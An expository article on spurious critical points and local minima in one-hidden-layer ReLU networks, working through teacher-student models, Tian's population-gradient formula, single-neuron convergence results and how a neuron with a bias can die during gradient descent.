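# Spurious critical points and local minima in one-hidden-layer neural networks, and when gradient descent escapes them

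## What does it mean for a network to be stuck at a spurious critical point?

A neural network with one hidden layer passes its input through a row of simple units, called neurons, and adds up their outputs. Gradient descent trains the network by computing how the error changes with each adjustable number, or weight, and then moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The error is not a convex function of the weights. Its surface can have several valleys, with passes and plains between them, so gradient descent can stop or slow down at weights that do not give the lowest error. This can happen at a spurious critical point, where the slope is zero but other weights would give a lower error.

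Even in networks with two or three neurons, it is hard to determine where spurious critical points lie and how harmful they are. Most theoretical work therefore uses a set-up in which the right answer is known in advance.

### The teacher and the student

A single hidden neuron computes ReLU(w·x), where x is the input, a vector of d numbers, w is the neuron's weight vector, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit. The neuron outputs zero on one half of the input space and rises linearly across the other half. The boundary between the halves passes through the origin, perpendicular to w. A more general neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x + b), where a is an output weight and b is a bias that shifts the boundary away from the origin. Much of the theory sets a = 1 and b = 0 for every neuron, as Tian (2017) does in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*.

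Now take two such networks. The teacher has k neurons with fixed weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, and it labels every input with its own output. The student has n neurons with trainable weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ, and training tries to make it reproduce the labels. The loss is half the average squared difference:

L = ½ E[(ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x) − ReLU(v₁·x) − … − ReLU(vₖ·x))²]

L is the population loss if the average E is over the whole input distribution. Averaging over a finite dataset gives a different loss surface, which can have spurious critical points that the population loss lacks.

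Let k = n = d = 2, so the inputs lie in a plane. One teacher neuron has a weight vector of length 1 pointing right, and the other has a weight vector of length 1 pointing up. The first is active on the right half of the plane and the second on the top half. The teacher's output is therefore x₁ + x₂ in the upper right quarter, x₁ in the lower right, x₂ in the upper left and zero in the lower left. Its graph has four flat pieces that meet in creases along the axes. The student also has two weight vectors, but their initial directions are random, so its creases are in the wrong places. Training rotates and rescales these vectors until the student's creases and slopes match the teacher's.

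The student can reach a loss of exactly zero in two ways. Student neuron 1 can match the right-pointing teacher neuron and student neuron 2 the other, or the reverse. Both work because the network adds its neurons' outputs, and the order doesn't affect the sum. With k distinct teacher neurons and a student of equal width, there are k! such arrangements, or 720 for k = 6. A wider student can also reach zero loss, for instance by setting its surplus weight vectors to zero.

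The teacher-student setup gives "stuck" an exact meaning. When the number of student neurons, n, is at least the number of teacher neurons, k, the lowest possible loss is zero. A local minimum is then spurious exactly when its loss is positive, as Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*. When n is less than k, the lowest possible loss may be positive, so a positive loss doesn't show that a minimum is spurious. In ordinary training, the lowest possible loss is unknown, so we can't tell from a loss that settles at 0.02 whether a lower one is possible.

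The two solutions also show why the loss surface cannot be convex. A convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive midway between them, but with Gaussian inputs the loss at the midpoint is about 0.09. At that point, both student arrows lie along the diagonal with length 0.71, so the student outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is wrong in two of the four quadrants.

### Kinds of critical point

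A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Each step of gradient descent is proportional to the gradient, so a run that lands exactly on a critical point never moves again. If a run only comes close, its path from there depends on the shape of the loss surface around the point.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, use a two-variable example that covers most cases:

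f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2

Its gradient is (x, y³ − y), which vanishes at (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has the entries 1 and 3y² − 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At (0, 1) and (0, −1) both entries are positive, the surface curves upwards in every direction, and the points are local minima: no nearby point has a lower value. At (0, 0) the entries are 1 and −1. The surface rises along x and falls along y, like a mountain pass, and the point is a saddle. Because the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, it is a strict saddle. (The definition of a strict saddle also admits local maxima, which does no harm, since descent leaves those too.)

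The basin of attraction of a point is the set of starting positions from which training ends at that point. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the upper half-plane in the example is the basin of (0, 1) and the lower half-plane is the basin of (0, −1). The saddle's basin is the x-axis, a line with no area, so a random start misses it with probability 1. A start can still fall close to that line, however, and near the saddle y grows roughly like eᵗ, so a run that begins at y = 0.000001 takes about 14 units of time for y to reach order 1.

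Both valleys in this example are equally deep, so neither is spurious. Adding a small tilt to the y part alone gives f(y) = y⁴/4 − y²/2 + y/10, which has a minimum of about −0.35 near y = −1.05 and a shallower one of about −0.15 near y = 0.95. The shallower one is a spurious local minimum. Gradient flow from any start above y ≈ 0.10 converges to it and never reaches the lower one.

Some saddles are not strict, meaning that their Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. For example, f(y) = y³ has zero slope and zero curvature at y = 0, yet every negative y gives a lower value. Gradient flow from a positive start y₀ follows y(t) = y₀/(1 + 3y₀t), which approaches zero but never crosses it. Starting from 1, it takes 33 units of time to reach 0.01 and 333 to reach 0.001. This saddle's basin includes half the line, so the argument that a random start always misses a saddle's basin applies only to strict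 saddles.

The remaining case is a flat region. A student with a single weight w, trained on the single input 1 with label 1, has loss f(w) = ½(1 − ReLU(w))². For every negative w, the loss is ½ and the gradient is zero. No neighbouring point has lower loss, so each of these points counts as a spurious local minimum. These minima are not strict in the sense of Zimmermann and colleagues, who require every other nearby point to be higher. A dead neuron, which is a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input in the data, is stuck in the same way.

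### The corner in ReLU

All of this assumes that a gradient exists, but ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Any number from 0 to 1 is a subgradient there, meaning the slope of a line that touches the graph at the corner and never rises above it. Software has to pick one of these, and PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* gives the rule for convex functions as the subgradient of smallest size, which is 0 for ReLU. TensorFlow and JAX also use 0.

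In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) state a theorem that, with exact arithmetic and a randomly chosen start and step size, training follows the same path with probability 1 whatever value is used for ReLU's slope at zero. They then trained two copies of a network on images of handwritten digits in 32-bit arithmetic, with identical starting weights and batches of data, using slope 0 in one copy and slope 1 in the other. The copies matched exactly until iteration 65, then diverged abruptly because the input to some neuron had rounded to exactly zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the difference disappeared.

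For the population loss under Gaussian inputs, the corner matters only when w = 0. If w is not zero, the inputs with w·x = 0 have probability zero, and averaging smooths the corner away. If w = 0, every input is at the corner, and the population loss has no well-defined gradient, as the formula below shows. The software convention gives the neuron a zero gradient there on all data, so a neuron without a bias that starts at exactly zero stays there.

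### Why Gaussian inputs, and what they buy

Guaranteeing that gradient descent efficiently finds the global optimum requires some assumption about the inputs. In *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) studied a network that applies one shared weight vector to separate patches of the input. Finding weights close to the optimum is NP-complete for arbitrary input distributions, so no efficient method is expected to work in every case. But when the inputs are standard Gaussian (independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1), gradient descent reaches the global optimum in polynomial time with high probability.

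A standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so averages over it can depend only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. Real data has no such symmetry, and that is the price of everything that follows from it. The gain is an exact formula. Multiplying out the square in L leaves only averages of products of two neurons, and for these

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = |w||v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

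where θ is the angle between w and v. The formula goes back to Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, who wanted it for something else: a measure of similarity between two inputs, averaged over the random weights of an infinitely wide network. Their version is twice as large.

The neurons' outputs depend only on the projection of x onto the plane of w and v. In polar coordinates, this projection has length r and direction φ, measured from w. Where the neurons are active, their outputs are |w| r cos φ and |v| r cos(φ − θ). Both are active only for directions between θ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of width π − θ. The integral of cos φ cos(φ − θ) over this arc is ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ). Multiplying by |w||v| and the average of r², which is 2, then dividing by 2π gives the result. As a check, parallel vectors give |w||v|/2, because half the inputs activate both neurons, and opposite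 vectors give zero.

For one student neuron w and one teacher neuron v, the loss becomes

L(w) = |w|²/4 + |v|²/4 − |w||v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π)

To find the gradient, we can split a small movement of w into lengthening and turning. Lengthening moves w along u, the unit vector in the direction of w, and turning moves it along p, the unit vector perpendicular to w on the side of v.

- Lengthening w raises the average product by |v|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π) per unit of length.
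- Moving w along p reduces θ at the rate 1/|w|. The derivative of sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ with respect to θ is −(π − θ) sin θ, so the average product rises by |v|(π − θ) sin θ/(2π) per unit moved.

Since v = |v|(cos θ u + sin θ p), the terms containing π − θ combine into a multiple of v, and the gradient of the average product is (|v| sin θ u + (π − θ)v)/(2π). Subtracting this from w/2, the gradient of |w|²/4, gives the formula that Tian published in 2017:

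∇L(w) = ½(w − v) + (1/2π)(θ v − |v| sin θ w/|w|)

The term ½(w − v) is the gradient for a neuron without the ReLU, halved because the ReLU passes only half the inputs. It points straight from the teacher to the student, so if it were the whole gradient, the only critical point would be w = v. The remaining terms come from the nonlinearity. With v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), for example, the gradient is about (−0.25, 0.34), so a descent step moves w towards v and shortens it. Because of the factor w/|w|, the gradient has no single limit as w shrinks to zero, since each direction of approach gives a different one.

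With more neurons, the gradient for each student neuron is a sum of such terms, one for every other neuron in the student and one for every neuron in the teacher, plus half its own weight vector. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, had the full expression for this gradient but could not solve for its zeros, and they suspected that no formula for them might exist.

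### Existence, arrival and delay

The loss surface alone determines whether a spurious critical point exists, but whether training reaches it also depends on the starting weights and the training method. How long training stays near the point is a separate question, since a run can linger there without ever converging to it. Researchers have often moved between these questions too quickly. Brutzkus and Globerson already complained that the landscape results of their day were "purely geometric" and had no direct implications for the convergence of any algorithm.

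Safran and Shamir prove that spurious local minima exist for certain students as wide as their teacher, and separately count how often gradient descent ends in one. In the smallest case, with six neurons, it did so in 3 of 1,000 runs. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) write that the teacher and the data fix the critical points, while the basins of attraction also depend on the optimiser. Two methods can therefore have different success rates on the same loss surface. Sandbrink and colleagues define a teacher's learnability as the probability that a randomly initialised student reaches the global minimum, and estimate it by the share of runs whose loss falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

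*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent can fit a linear target with two ReLU neurons from finitely many samples, even on a landscape the paper calls "highly degenerate and saddle-rich". The guarantee does not cover every random start, since with only two neurons some constant chance of failure remains.

The two-arrow picture illustrates all three questions in one model. Lengthening the diagonal arrows at the midpoint from 0.71 to about 0.76 gives an exact critical point. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove that this point is a strict saddle and that, for teacher arrows at most 90 degrees apart, the population loss has no spurious local minimum at which both student weight vectors are nonzero. This answers the question of existence. By a separate theorem, gradient flow from almost every start ends with the two student arrows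 matching the two teacher arrows, in either order. Yet from a small, balanced start that does not point almost directly away from the diagonal, both arrows first move close to the saddle and stay there for a time before they split. In simulations from small random starts, the time until the split grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the input dimension, while the time from the split to the teacher hardly changed.

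While gradient descent lingers near a saddle point, the loss barely changes, and a plot of the loss against time looks much as it would at a spurious minimum. The gradient is small in both cases, so its size is not enough to distinguish them. Safran and Shamir therefore ran gradient descent until the gradient had almost vanished, and accepted a point as close to a spurious minimum only after a computer had verified, with guaranteed precision, that every eigenvalue of the Hessian was positive and that the loss was too high for a global minimum.

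## Can a single neuron without a bias get stuck, and how does that depend on the data?

The smallest case of the problem is a one-neuron student learning from a one-neuron teacher. We can solve this case completely for Gaussian inputs, where the student converges to the teacher from every starting point except those on a single half-line. That result depends on the symmetry of the Gaussian. On some other inputs the same student almost always gets stuck, and for some sets of labels its loss has exponentially many local minima.

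### The Gaussian case in full

Collecting the terms of Tian's formula in a different order gives

∇L(w) = ½w − (1/2π)(|v| sin θ w/|w| + (π − θ)v)

At a critical point every component of this vector is zero, including the component at right angles to w. The terms ½w and |v| sin θ w/|w| both point along w, so they contribute nothing to it. Only the term in v does, and since v extends a distance |v| sin θ at right angles to w, the component is

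−(π − θ)|v| sin θ / (2π)

This is zero only if θ = 0 or θ = π. If θ = 0, the gradient is ½(w − v), so w must equal v. If θ = π, sin θ and π − θ are both zero, so the gradient is ½w, which is zero only if w = 0. The teacher v is therefore the only critical point away from the origin.

The population loss is not differentiable at the origin, but it falls in every direction from there except the one exactly opposite the teacher. For a very short w, the loss differs from its value at the origin by about −|w||v|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π), which is negative for every angle θ below π. At θ = π, the loss rises as |w|²/4. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, call the origin a non-differentiable saddle point.

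If the student starts exactly opposite the teacher, it is active only on inputs where the teacher outputs zero, so it can lower the loss only by outputting less. The gradient is ½w, which is parallel to w, so the student's direction never changes. Gradient flow gives w(t) = w(0)e^(−t/2). The student shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and its loss approaches |v|²/4, the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

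The starting points with this fate form a half-line, which has no area, so a random start misses it with probability 1. (The exception is d = 1, where the half-line is half of the whole space and a symmetric random start fails half the time.)

A run that starts elsewhere cannot drift onto the half-line later. Dividing the sideways motion by the student's length gives the rate at which the angle changes under gradient flow:

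dθ/dt = −(π − θ)|v| sin θ / (2π|w|)

This is negative for every angle strictly between 0 and π, so the student always turns towards the teacher. Its length follows

d|w|/dt = −|w|/2 + |v|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/(2π)

The second term is positive and increases as the angle falls. When the student's norm is small enough, this term outweighs the first and the norm grows again, so the student can't shrink to zero either. The teacher is therefore the only point gradient flow can converge to.

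A student that starts almost opposite the teacher still escapes, but slowly. Suppose both have length 1 and the student starts 0.01 radians away from the opposite direction. In an approximate solution of the two equations, the student first shrinks to a length of about 0.003. After about 11.5 units of time, it turns quickly towards the teacher and grows. Starting ten times closer to the opposite direction adds only about 4.6 units. Such starts are rare in high dimensions, because a random vector is nearly at right angles to any fixed one.

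### Inputs and activations that defeat gradient descent

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, begin with a non-Gaussian case in which none of this holds. Their dataset has d inputs, one on each coordinate axis at distance 1 from the origin. In two dimensions, for example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and if the teacher is (0.71, 0.71), both inputs have the label 0.71.

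The first input affects only the weight w₁ and the second only w₂. A student that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) is inactive on the first input, so w₁ has zero gradient and stays at −0.5, while w₂ rises to 0.71. The final loss is 0.125, half the loss of a student that outputs zero everywhere. Small changes to w₁ don't affect the loss, so the student ends in a flat region of spurious local minima.

If each starting weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all d of them have the right sign with probability 2⁻ᵈ. Yehudai and Shamir prove that, with probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of the weights start on the wrong side and never move. The loss then stays at or above 1/(8d), a quarter of the loss for zero output. For any initialisation that draws the weights independently, they can make gradient descent fail by choosing which side of the origin each input lies on. It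 fails because of the empty space between the inputs, where there is no data to keep the student turning. The small number of inputs is not the cause, since the argument also works for smooth distributions concentrated around the same points.

Their other example keeps the Gaussian inputs but uses a periodic activation. Take σ(z) = sin(sz)/s, whose slope never exceeds 1, and a teacher v of length 1. At w = 0 the gradient is −e^(−s²/2) v, so a descent step moves toward the teacher, but the gradient's length is 0.61 for s = 1, about 0.000004 for s = 5 and about 2 × 10⁻²² for s = 10. When the activation oscillates quickly, positive and negative contributions cancel and the gradient hardly depends on where the teacher is. Even exponentially small noise can then make the training path independent of the teacher for exponentially many steps.

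Yehudai and Shamir therefore consider only activations that never decrease. This restriction may be stricter than necessary, since it excludes SiLU and GELU, two common activations that dip slightly below zero before they rise. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) extends the analysis to such functions, provided their increasing part dominates.

If an activation's slope never falls below some positive number, gradient descent with a small enough step converges to the teacher from any start, provided that the inputs vary in every direction and are not too large. The position of the inputs matters so much for ReLU because half of it is flat. The leaky ReLU replaces that half with a gentle slope, so its slope is always positive. On the two-input dataset above, it would give w₁ a small gradient, and the student would eventually recover.

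### The spread condition

For ReLU, Yehudai and Shamir exclude datasets with such gaps by requiring the inputs to cover a small disc around the origin when projected onto the plane that contains w and v. The projected distribution must have a density of at least β at every point within distance α of the origin, and the same α and β must work for every choice of w.

A standard Gaussian meets the condition with α = 1 and β ≈ 0.097 in any number of dimensions, because its projection onto any plane is the same two-dimensional Gaussian. A uniform distribution over a ball also meets it. A finite dataset never does, because isolated points have no density. The theorems that rely on this condition apply to the population loss, or to finite samples large enough that their loss approximates it.

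Under the condition, the gradient points in a useful direction almost everywhere. The quantity to watch is ∇L(w)·(w − v). If it is positive, a small enough descent step brings the student closer to the teacher. Written out, it is the average over the inputs of

(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) (w·x − v·x)

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, so no input contributes a negative amount. We can therefore discard most of the inputs and still have a lower bound. Yehudai and Shamir keep only those within the disc on which both neurons are active. There ReLU is the identity, and the expression becomes (w·x − v·x)². These inputs fill a pie slice of angle π − θ, and the density inside it is at least β. If the angle between student and teacher is at most π − δ and |w| is at most 2, then

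∇L(w)·(w − v) ≥ (α⁴β / (8√2)) sin³(δ/4) |w − v|²

As the student approaches the direction opposite the teacher, the slice shrinks to nothing and the guarantee is lost. For ReLU, the only possible critical point besides the teacher is therefore again the origin, and this holds for a far larger family of distributions than the Gaussian.

The bound is good evidence that the student approaches the teacher, but it is too loose to estimate the speed well. For Gaussian inputs and perpendicular student and teacher vectors of length 1, the exact formula gives about 0.30|w − v|², whereas the bound with the best choice of α gives 0.0017|w − v|².

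### From one half to nearly 1

To prove convergence from this inequality, one has to show that the student never gets too close to the opposite direction. Yehudai and Shamir do this in two ways.

One of them works for all distributions that meet the spread condition and have bounded inputs. If the student starts less than distance 1 from a teacher of length 1, the angle between them is below 90 degrees and the inequality applies. The distance then shrinks, so the inequality keeps applying and the student converges exponentially fast. The sphere of radius 1 around the teacher passes through the origin and is nearly flat there, so about half of all short starting vectors lie inside it. The argument therefore guarantees convergence with probability close to one half from a random start with small enough variance. This holds for gradient flow, gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

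Yehudai and Shamir prove a much stronger result for inputs that have the same distribution in every direction. Under gradient flow, the angle never increases, as in the Gaussian calculation above, and the student cannot shrink to zero while the angle stays away from π. If the rate of convergence is fixed in advance, a standard random start therefore succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in d. If no rate is fixed, a start fails only when its angle is exactly π.

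The angle argument no longer holds when the inputs are off-centre. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in the plane with Gaussian inputs centred at (0, 1), a teacher at (1, 0) and students starting at (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0). All three students reached the teacher, but the angle grew at first. The third started exactly opposite the teacher, where the gradient is about (−0.5, 0.4), and the second component moved it off the half-line. With centred inputs, symmetry makes that component zero, so a student starting there stays on the half-line and gets stuck.

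Those runs suggested that the success probability of one half was a limit of the proof more than of the training, and a year later Vardi and colleagues confirmed it. They track the loss instead of the angle. If student and teacher were never active on the same input, the student's loss would be at least L(0), the loss for zero output, because all its output would be error. A loss below L(0) by some margin therefore guarantees a certain amount of overlap, which makes gradient descent move the student toward the teacher. Small enough steps never raise the loss, so a student whose loss starts below L(0) keeps its overlap, stays away from the origin and converges to the teacher.

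The loss at a random start must also be below L(0). For a short w, the overlap with the teacher lowers the loss in proportion to |w|, while the student's output raises it only in proportion to |w|². The loss is therefore below L(0) at any short enough start whose angle to the teacher is at most 135 degrees, and in high dimensions nearly every random start meets this angle condition. The probability of success rises from about one half to at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), so the chance of failure falls exponentially with d. Besides the spread condition, the result requires that the inputs be bounded and not concentrated in thin slabs. Vardi and colleagues give the full proof for a student with a trainable bias and remark that it is easy to adapt to a student without one.

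### Labels that no neuron fits

So far a teacher neuron has supplied every label, but much older work on finite datasets did not assume this. In *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996), Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that the squared loss of one neuron can have ⌊m/d⌋ᵈ local minima on m training examples in d dimensions. They illustrated a case with ten examples in two dimensions and 25 minima. For a hundred examples in ten dimensions, the formula gives ten billion.

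Auer and colleagues use a neuron with the logistic function, an S-shaped activation that levels off at 0 and 1. With one weight and one example, the loss has a minimum where the output matches the label, and it flattens out for large weights because the neuron saturates. A second example with the same label and a much larger input has its minimum much closer to zero, and its loss is nearly constant elsewhere. The summed loss therefore has two local minima, and each further example can add another. In d dimensions, Auer and colleagues divide the examples among the coordinate axes. The loss is then a sum of d separate functions of one weight, and combining any local minimum from each function gives a local minimum of the total loss.

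A single ReLU neuron can get stuck because of the labels, much as it could if ReLU leveled off for large inputs. Take a single weight w and two examples: input 1 with label 1, and input −1 with label 2. A positive w can fit only the first example, and a negative w only the second. The loss has a local minimum of 1 at w = 1 and a global minimum of 0.25 at w = −2, separated by a local maximum of 1.25 at w = 0. Gradient flow from any positive w therefore ends at w = 1, the worse minimum. Repeating the two examples on each of d axes gives 2ᵈ local minima, of which only one is global.

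All these constructions break the assumption of realisability, that some setting of the neuron fits every label. Auer and colleagues also prove that if a perfect setting w* exists and the activation never decreases, the loss never falls along a straight line away from w*. This rules out a separate local minimum with higher loss all around it, because the loss would have to fall along the line from w* to that minimum. Plateaus are still possible, and for a ReLU neuron, gaps in the inputs are enough to create them. Yehudai and Shamir's two-input dataset has a perfect teacher but still traps the student, because the loss rises along the line from the teacher and then stays flat.

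The neuron can get stuck partly because of the squared loss. Auer and colleagues show that every increasing, differentiable activation has a matching loss that is convex for one neuron, whatever the labels are. For the logistic function, this loss is the cross-entropy commonly used in classification. The corresponding gradient for ReLU is (ReLU(w·x) − y)x, which omits the factor σ′ that makes the squared-loss gradient zero on inputs where the neuron is inactive. In the two-input dataset, descending this gradient would increase w₁ even while the neuron is inactive.

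### What noise does

Noise that averages to zero at every input only adds a constant to the population loss. If the label is ReLU(v·x) plus such noise, the cross term in the squared error averages to zero, so the shape of the loss surface doesn't change. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, prove the corresponding result for training on a finite sample. With roughly 1/ε² examples, gradient descent finds weights with a loss of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the lowest population loss that any neuron with a weight vector of length at most 1 can reach. For ReLU, the proof again needs the spread condition.

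Frei and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for the agnostic setting, in which the labels can be anything. For strictly increasing activations, gradient descent reaches a constant multiple of OPT, plus ε. For ReLU, it reaches a multiple of the square root of OPT, which is much worse when OPT is small. For example, if OPT is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01. The square root enters because w·x and v·x can differ greatly on an input where both neurons output zero, so a small error in the output does not imply a small error in the weights. Frei and colleagues were unsure whether the square root reflects a real failure of gradient descent or a weakness in their proof.

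These guarantees can coexist with bad local minima. For strictly increasing activations the multiple of OPT is at least 14, so a run would still satisfy the guarantee if it ended at a minimum with four times the best possible loss, as in the two-example case above. The guarantee is strong when a neuron can fit the labels almost perfectly, but it rules out very little when the best fit is poor.

The ReLU result also assumes that gradient descent starts exactly at the origin, where ReLU's slope is set to 1. Frei and colleagues describe this slope as standard in software, but software usually sets it to 0, and gradient descent would then never leave the origin. From a small random start, the theorem holds only with probability near one half.

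Later work removed the square root. *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022) adds a regularisation term to the squared loss and shows that, in the settings it studies, essentially all stationary points of the regularised loss are approximately optimal. For ReLU and many other activations, *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2023) gets within a constant factor of OPT under much milder assumptions on the inputs than earlier methods needed.

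*Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives strong evidence that, without some assumption on the inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a loss within a constant factor of the best. Frei and colleagues' result for strictly increasing activations doesn't contradict this, because their multiple of OPT grows as the activation gets flatter over the range of the data, and a sigmoid is extremely flat for large inputs. Frei and colleagues also cite a 2019 result by Goel and co-authors that, even for Gaussian inputs, reaching OPT + ε with a ReLU is as hard as learning sparse parities with noise, a problem widely believed to be intractable. A constant factor is therefore a reasonable target when the labels are arbitrary.

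The most recent guarantees cover more problems, sometimes by replacing ordinary gradient descent. In *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025) achieve a loss within a constant factor of the optimum on Gaussian inputs for essentially every non-decreasing activation, including ones with jumps, even when the activation is unknown. Their updates follow a specially built vector field instead of the gradient. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) gives an algorithm for data from several groups with different distributions. The squared distance between the weights it returns and the best ones is at most a constant times the optimal loss, plus ε.

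## What changes when the neuron has a bias?

Without a bias, the boundary of a neuron's active region passes through the origin. If the inputs surround the origin, the neuron is active on a good share of them, whichever way its weight vector points. A bias can move the boundary so far that the neuron is inactive on every input. Its gradient is then zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it.

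The student is now ReLU(w·x + b) and the teacher is ReLU(v·x + b*), and training adjusts both w and b. The student is active beyond a boundary whose signed distance from the origin, in the direction of w, is the student's offset s = −b/|w|. The active region contains the origin when s is negative. If s is larger than the length of the longest input, the student outputs zero on all the data.

A neuron with a bias is formally a neuron without one in d + 1 dimensions. Appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every input gives X = (x, 1), and appending the bias to each weight vector gives W = (w, b) for the student and V = (v, b*) for the teacher, so w·x + b = W·X. However, these extended inputs can violate the spread condition, which requires the inputs to have positive density on a disc around the origin when projected onto the plane of student and teacher. If the student differs from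 the teacher only in its bias, the condition fails however well x itself is spread. The plane of W and V then contains the axis of the extra coordinate, so the projected inputs all lie on a line at distance 1 from the origin and have no density in the plane.

The earlier proofs don't apply when the neuron has a bias, and Vardi and colleagues show that gradient descent itself can fail on inputs where a student without a bias succeeds.

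### Frozen at the start, or dead by the end

Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius ε, and every weight and the bias start at random values between −1 and 1. The weight vector is at most √d long, so w·x never exceeds ε√d. If the bias starts below −ε√d, the student outputs zero on every input and gradient descent never changes its parameters. The probability of such a bias is (1 − ε√d)/2, which is 45% for d = 100 and ε = 0.01 and approaches one half as the ball shrinks. Yehudai and Shamir proved that without the bias, gradient flow from the same random weights reaches the teacher with probability 1.

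The result matters only when ε is small compared with 1/√d. Inputs with variance 1 in each coordinate have lengths near √d, and a bias between −1 and 1 then hardly shifts the boundary relative to the data. An obvious remedy is to start the bias at zero. Some software does this by default, though PyTorch's standard linear layer draws the bias from the same range as the weights.

Starting the bias at zero doesn't always help. If the inputs fill a ball of any radius r, and the teacher has |v| = 1 and b* = −r(1 − 1/(2d²)), then the teacher is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball. For d = 10, an input has to reach 99.5% of the way to the edge in the teacher's direction. A student with zero bias is active on half of the ball, and in high dimensions nearly every student that points more than 90 degrees away from the teacher is inactive on the whole cap. Vardi and colleagues prove that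 the student misses the cap with probability approaching one half as d grows, and that gradient flow then never reaches the teacher. The length of the starting weight vector makes no difference.

The student fails because the teacher outputs zero on every input that activates the student. The same thing happens without a bias when the student starts exactly opposite its teacher. Gradient descent again shortens w without turning it, but now also pushes b below zero, so the offset grows and the active region slides towards the edge of the ball, on the side away from the teacher.

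### A student that dies in one dimension

A one-dimensional example shows the whole process. Let x be uniform on [−1, 1], let the teacher be ReLU(x − 0.5), and start the student as ReLU(−x). The teacher is active for x > 0.5 and the student for x < 0.

Write the student as ReLU(−mx + b), with m = 1 and b = 0 at the start. Its offset is s = −b/m, and it is active from x = −1 up to x = −s. Averaging over that interval gives the gradient flow

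dm/dt = −m(1 − s)²(2 + s)/12

db/dt = −m(1 − s)²/4

Both rates are negative, so the student's slope flattens while its bias falls. Combining them gives the motion of the offset:

ds/dt = (1 − s)²(3 + 2s + s²)/12

This is positive for every s from 0 up to 1, so the student's active interval keeps shrinking towards x = −1 and never meets the teacher's. The interval's width, 1 − s, eventually falls roughly as 2/t, so under gradient flow the student dies only in the limit. It converges to ReLU(−0.556x − 0.556), which is zero everywhere on [−1, 1].

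The loss starts at about 0.0938. Of this, 0.0833 comes from the student's own output and 0.0104 from the teacher's. Training removes the first part entirely and leaves the second untouched:

½ · ½ ∫ (x − 0.5)² dx = 1/96 ≈ 0.0104, with the integral running from 0.5 to 1

This is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. A plot of the run would show the loss falling by almost 90% and levelling off, much as it does in a successful run. The student also gets closer to the teacher, since the distance between W and V falls from 2.06 to 1.56.

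A dead student always has the loss of the zero function, L(0) = ½E[ReLU(v·x + b*)²], which is small when the teacher's outputs are small. For the uniform ball and its thin cap, this loss is negligible, below 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ when r = 1 and d = 10.

Vardi and colleagues therefore change the input distribution so that the failure leaves a large loss. They spread half of the probability over the outer part of the cap, where x₁ > r(1 − 1/(4d²)), and the other half over the rest of the ball. The density is still uniform wherever the student is active, so the student dies as before. The teacher, however, outputs at least r/(4d²) on half of all inputs, so the remaining loss is at least r²/(64d⁴), which grows without limit as r increases. The distribution is contrived, since it concentrates on the small region where this teacher is active, but it rules out a general guarantee that a dead student has low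 loss.

### The full list of critical points

For inputs with a density of at least β throughout a ball of radius R and none outside it, Vardi and colleagues find every critical point except the origin, where the loss is not differentiable. A student is at a critical point exactly when one of these holds:

- W = V, the global minimum.
- w = 0 and b < 0.
- w ≠ 0 and the offset −b/|w| is at least R.

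In the last two cases the student is dead and its loss is L(0). These cases form the region b < 0 and |w| ≤ −b/R, which is a cone around the negative half of the bias axis. A student strictly inside the cone has a boundary some distance beyond the data, so it stays dead under small changes to its weights and bias. The region therefore has positive volume, whereas without a bias the only critical point besides the teacher was the origin.

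Every point inside the cone is a spurious local minimum, where the loss is flat in all directions. On the cone's surface, the student's boundary touches the data at one point. If the teacher is active at that point of contact, slightly increasing the student's bias lowers the loss. The student's parameters are then at a saddle point by the usual definition, although the gradient is zero and gradient descent started there does not move. If the teacher is inactive near the point of contact, the parameters are still at a local minimum, and the one-dimensional run ends at a minimum of this kind.

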